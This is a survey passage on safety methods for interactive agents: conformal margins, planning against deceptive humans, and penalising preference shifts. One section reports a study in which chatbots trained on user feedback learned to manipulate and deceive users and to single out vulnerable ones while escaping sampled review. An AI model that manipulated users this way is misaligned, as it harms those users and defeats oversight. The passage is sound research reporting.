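Conformal prediction converts a model's past errors into a safety margin, and it works with any model, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. Suppose a car uses a network to predict pedestrians' paths, and the designer has records of 99 crossings that were not in the network's training data. For each crossing, the designer measures the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. The 90th smallest of these errors is 0.5 m. In a new crossing, the pedestrian will stay within 0.5 m of the predicted path with at least 90% probability, so the car adds 0.5 m to its usual clearance.

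The guarantee requires the new crossing to be exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Rahaman (2026) points out in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantee no longer holds if conditions such as traffic density or visibility change. The paper's method uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to generate data for the new conditions, and widens the margin to allow for errors in that data.

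An agent that influences its partners breaks the condition through its own behavior. Once the car leaves more room, pedestrians may cross more boldly, in which case the recorded errors no longer apply. If the designer collects new records and calculates a new margin, the car's driving changes again, and pedestrians may respond differently again.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat this cycle until the margin stops changing. They simulated three vehicles that all used conformal margins around each other. When they calibrated the margins only once, 40.4% of the vehicles' positions fell outside them, against a target of 10%. Four rounds of recalibration reduced this to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor in each round. With two vehicles, only one of which used margins, calibrating once made the margins too wide. Only 0.3% of positions fell outside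 them, against a target of 15%, and the overcautious vehicle sometimes got stuck.

Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies only once the margins have settled. In the three-vehicle test, the margins of the version without retraining began to change again after further rounds.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for a guarantee in every round. They assume a limit κ on how far a pedestrian's path can shift, through the car's change of plan, for each metre by which the margin changes. If the current margin is r and the latest records call for a smaller margin q, the next margin is

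r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

Suppose the car starts with a cautious margin of 2 m, a margin of only 0.5 m is needed based on the records, and κ is 0.5. The next margin is then 1 m. This is enough because reducing the margin by 1 m can shift the pedestrian's path by at most 0.5 m, which is added to the 0.5 m from the records. A car that reduced its margin directly to 0.5 m would have no allowance for the pedestrian's reaction.

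In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the cautious rule kept about 90% or more of paths inside the margin throughout. When the researchers recalibrated without allowing for the reaction, almost no paths stayed inside it in the early rounds. In a second simulation, which used small drones, even the methods that didn't allow for the reaction had no collisions, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions.

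The limit κ brings back the assumption that partners react similarly to similar behaviour. Both methods also assume that the partner reacts to the car's current policy and does not learn from one encounter to the next. In each round, they collect 200 to 1,000 runs under a single policy, as if each run involved a new partner. The commuting driver would behave differently on the 200th drive than on the first, even if the car's policy never changed.

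Another option is adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin continuously, widening it after each miss and narrowing it after each success. It works even when behaviour shifts in arbitrary ways, but Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that such methods can guarantee only an average over time. A car could miss often during one bad week if it missed less often later. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a related safety filter that becomes more or less cautious as the robot's uncertainty about the person changes.

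### Planning over what the agent will learn

Safety margins and monitors usually don't account for what the robot will learn later. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the robot plan for this learning. For example, a car may not know whether the person crossing ahead is on foot or on a Segway, which is much faster. The car can safely approach if the person's next movements will reveal which it is while there is still time to brake.

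Their method treats safety as a game over the joint state z, made up of everyone's positions and the robot's belief. Leaving out sensor noise and other disturbances, the value of a state is

V(z) = min{ g(z), max{ ℓ(z), max_u min_o V(z′) } }

Here g is negative when the robot has failed, for example by colliding, and ℓ is zero or more when it has reached its target. The robot chooses u, the other person chooses o, and z′ is the state that follows, including the robot's updated belief. If V(z) is zero or more, the robot can reach its target safely whatever the person does. The person in this game may behave deceptively, for instance by alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider to keep the robot uncertain.

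The game's only restriction on the person is that each action must fit at least one type that the robot currently gives a probability above some threshold, such as 20%. With a threshold of zero, the robot would have to guard against every type all the time.

In a problem small enough to solve almost exactly, the robot had no failures in 1,000 simulated trials when people respected the restriction. It finished in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for a robot that guarded against everything. When people could act like types that the robot considered only 5% likely, it failed in 3.3% of trials, while the fully cautious robot still never failed.

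The more realistic version had too many dimensions to solve exactly, so Hu and colleagues approximated the solution with reinforcement learning and lost the guarantee. The robot now failed in 5.7% of trials against an adversary who respected the restriction, and in 36.4% against one who didn't. A fully cautious robot failed in 8.1% of trials against the second adversary, but it did not complete the task in 84% of them. With simulated people who were walking to a goal, the learned filter did best, failing in 0.5% of trials.

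The researchers also used the method with a large neural network that predicts traffic, treating the network's changing forecasts as the robot's learning. This is encouraging for learned partner models, because the filter doesn't need a formula for the update. But the main comparison covered a single junction, and all the adversaries were simulated.

Filters like this one protect people during an encounter, but they also affect what people learn from it. Other drivers learn that they can cut in front of a car that always brakes in time, as people learned to do with the accommodating robot in Mun and colleagues' merging study. The designer therefore still has to ask how the agent, with its filter running, affects its partners over months.

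### Influence that users reward

None of the methods above would detect an agent that changes people's minds without physical contact. The agent's reward does not reliably rule out harmful influence either, even when the people affected provide that reward.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Like RILI, they inferred what type of partner they had and chose the influence that worked on that type.

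Such targeted harm is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and the average score hardly changes if those users do badly. The researchers also tried further safety training, and used other language models to filter out bad conversations during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation became subtler. All the users were simulated, so the study shows what this kind of training rewards but doesn't measure how often deployed chatbots harm people. In a milder example, from Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people, choosing replies for their persuasive effect made the replies less accurate.

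### Penalising shifts from a baseline

One response is to predict the agent's influence before deployment and penalise the unwanted part. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender that maximises engagement over a long period can increase it by changing users' preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. The researchers trained a model on records of users' past behaviour to predict how preferences change, then used it to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences.

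They also defined a range of "safe shifts", such as the changes that users would go through without the system's interference. In simplified form, training then looks for the recommender that would

maximise engagement − λ d(induced preferences, baseline preferences)

where d measures the distance between the two and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In simulations, recommenders trained to stay close to the baseline avoided manipulative behaviour and still kept users engaged.

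This makes a learned dynamics model part of the safety check, so any error in the model can also make the check wrong. The baseline is particularly hard to learn. If every user in the records has always had some recommender, the data contain no examples of how preferences develop without one. The penalty also covers only what the model represents. A recommender could leave a user's measured interests unchanged and still make the user more anxious.

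Even with a perfect model, designers would still have to choose a baseline for measuring preference shifts. Suppose a user's interest in politics is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and would rise to 0.5 over the next year without the system. A recommender that pushes it to 0.7 has shifted it by 0.4 from today's level, but by only 0.2 from the level it would have reached naturally. If shifts are penalized relative to today's preferences, the recommender can avoid the penalty by holding the user at 0.3, which prevents a change the user would have made alone. Penalizing departures from natural change instead would discourage the system from helping someone whose gambling would otherwise get worse.

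A penalty on every change would also rule out useful influence, such as the robot arm's teaching in Tian and colleagues' study.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They model a person whose reward function can change, partly because of the AI system's actions, and compare eight definitions of acting in that person's interest. Each definition either permits influence that seems undesirable or makes the system too cautious to be useful. For instance, a system that serves only a person's present wishes may fail to encourage a hobby they would come to love, while one that counts their later wishes can score higher by making them easier to please.

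### Who sets the baseline

The choice of baseline determines whose view of a good change counts, and the party best placed to choose it often has the most to gain. A company that sells advertising earns more when users spend longer on its service. It could choose a baseline that makes longer use look natural, such as the behavior of users of its previous recommender.

Users could decide for themselves which influence is acceptable, but if they set limits in advance, they can't foresee every change they would welcome. If they judge afterwards, the system may have shaped their preferences, so their approval is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable. The designer would learn more by asking the same people before, during and after a trial, and comparing them with a group who used a version that doesn't plan its influence. The comparison group would also provide a measured baseline to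 replace one estimated by a model.

An outside body could set minimum standards, such as a ban on deception, without deciding what everyone should want. These standards matter most for partners who never agreed to take part. Users of a recommender can change its settings or stop using it, but the driver behind the commuting car has no such control and may not even know that the car is braking to teach them something.
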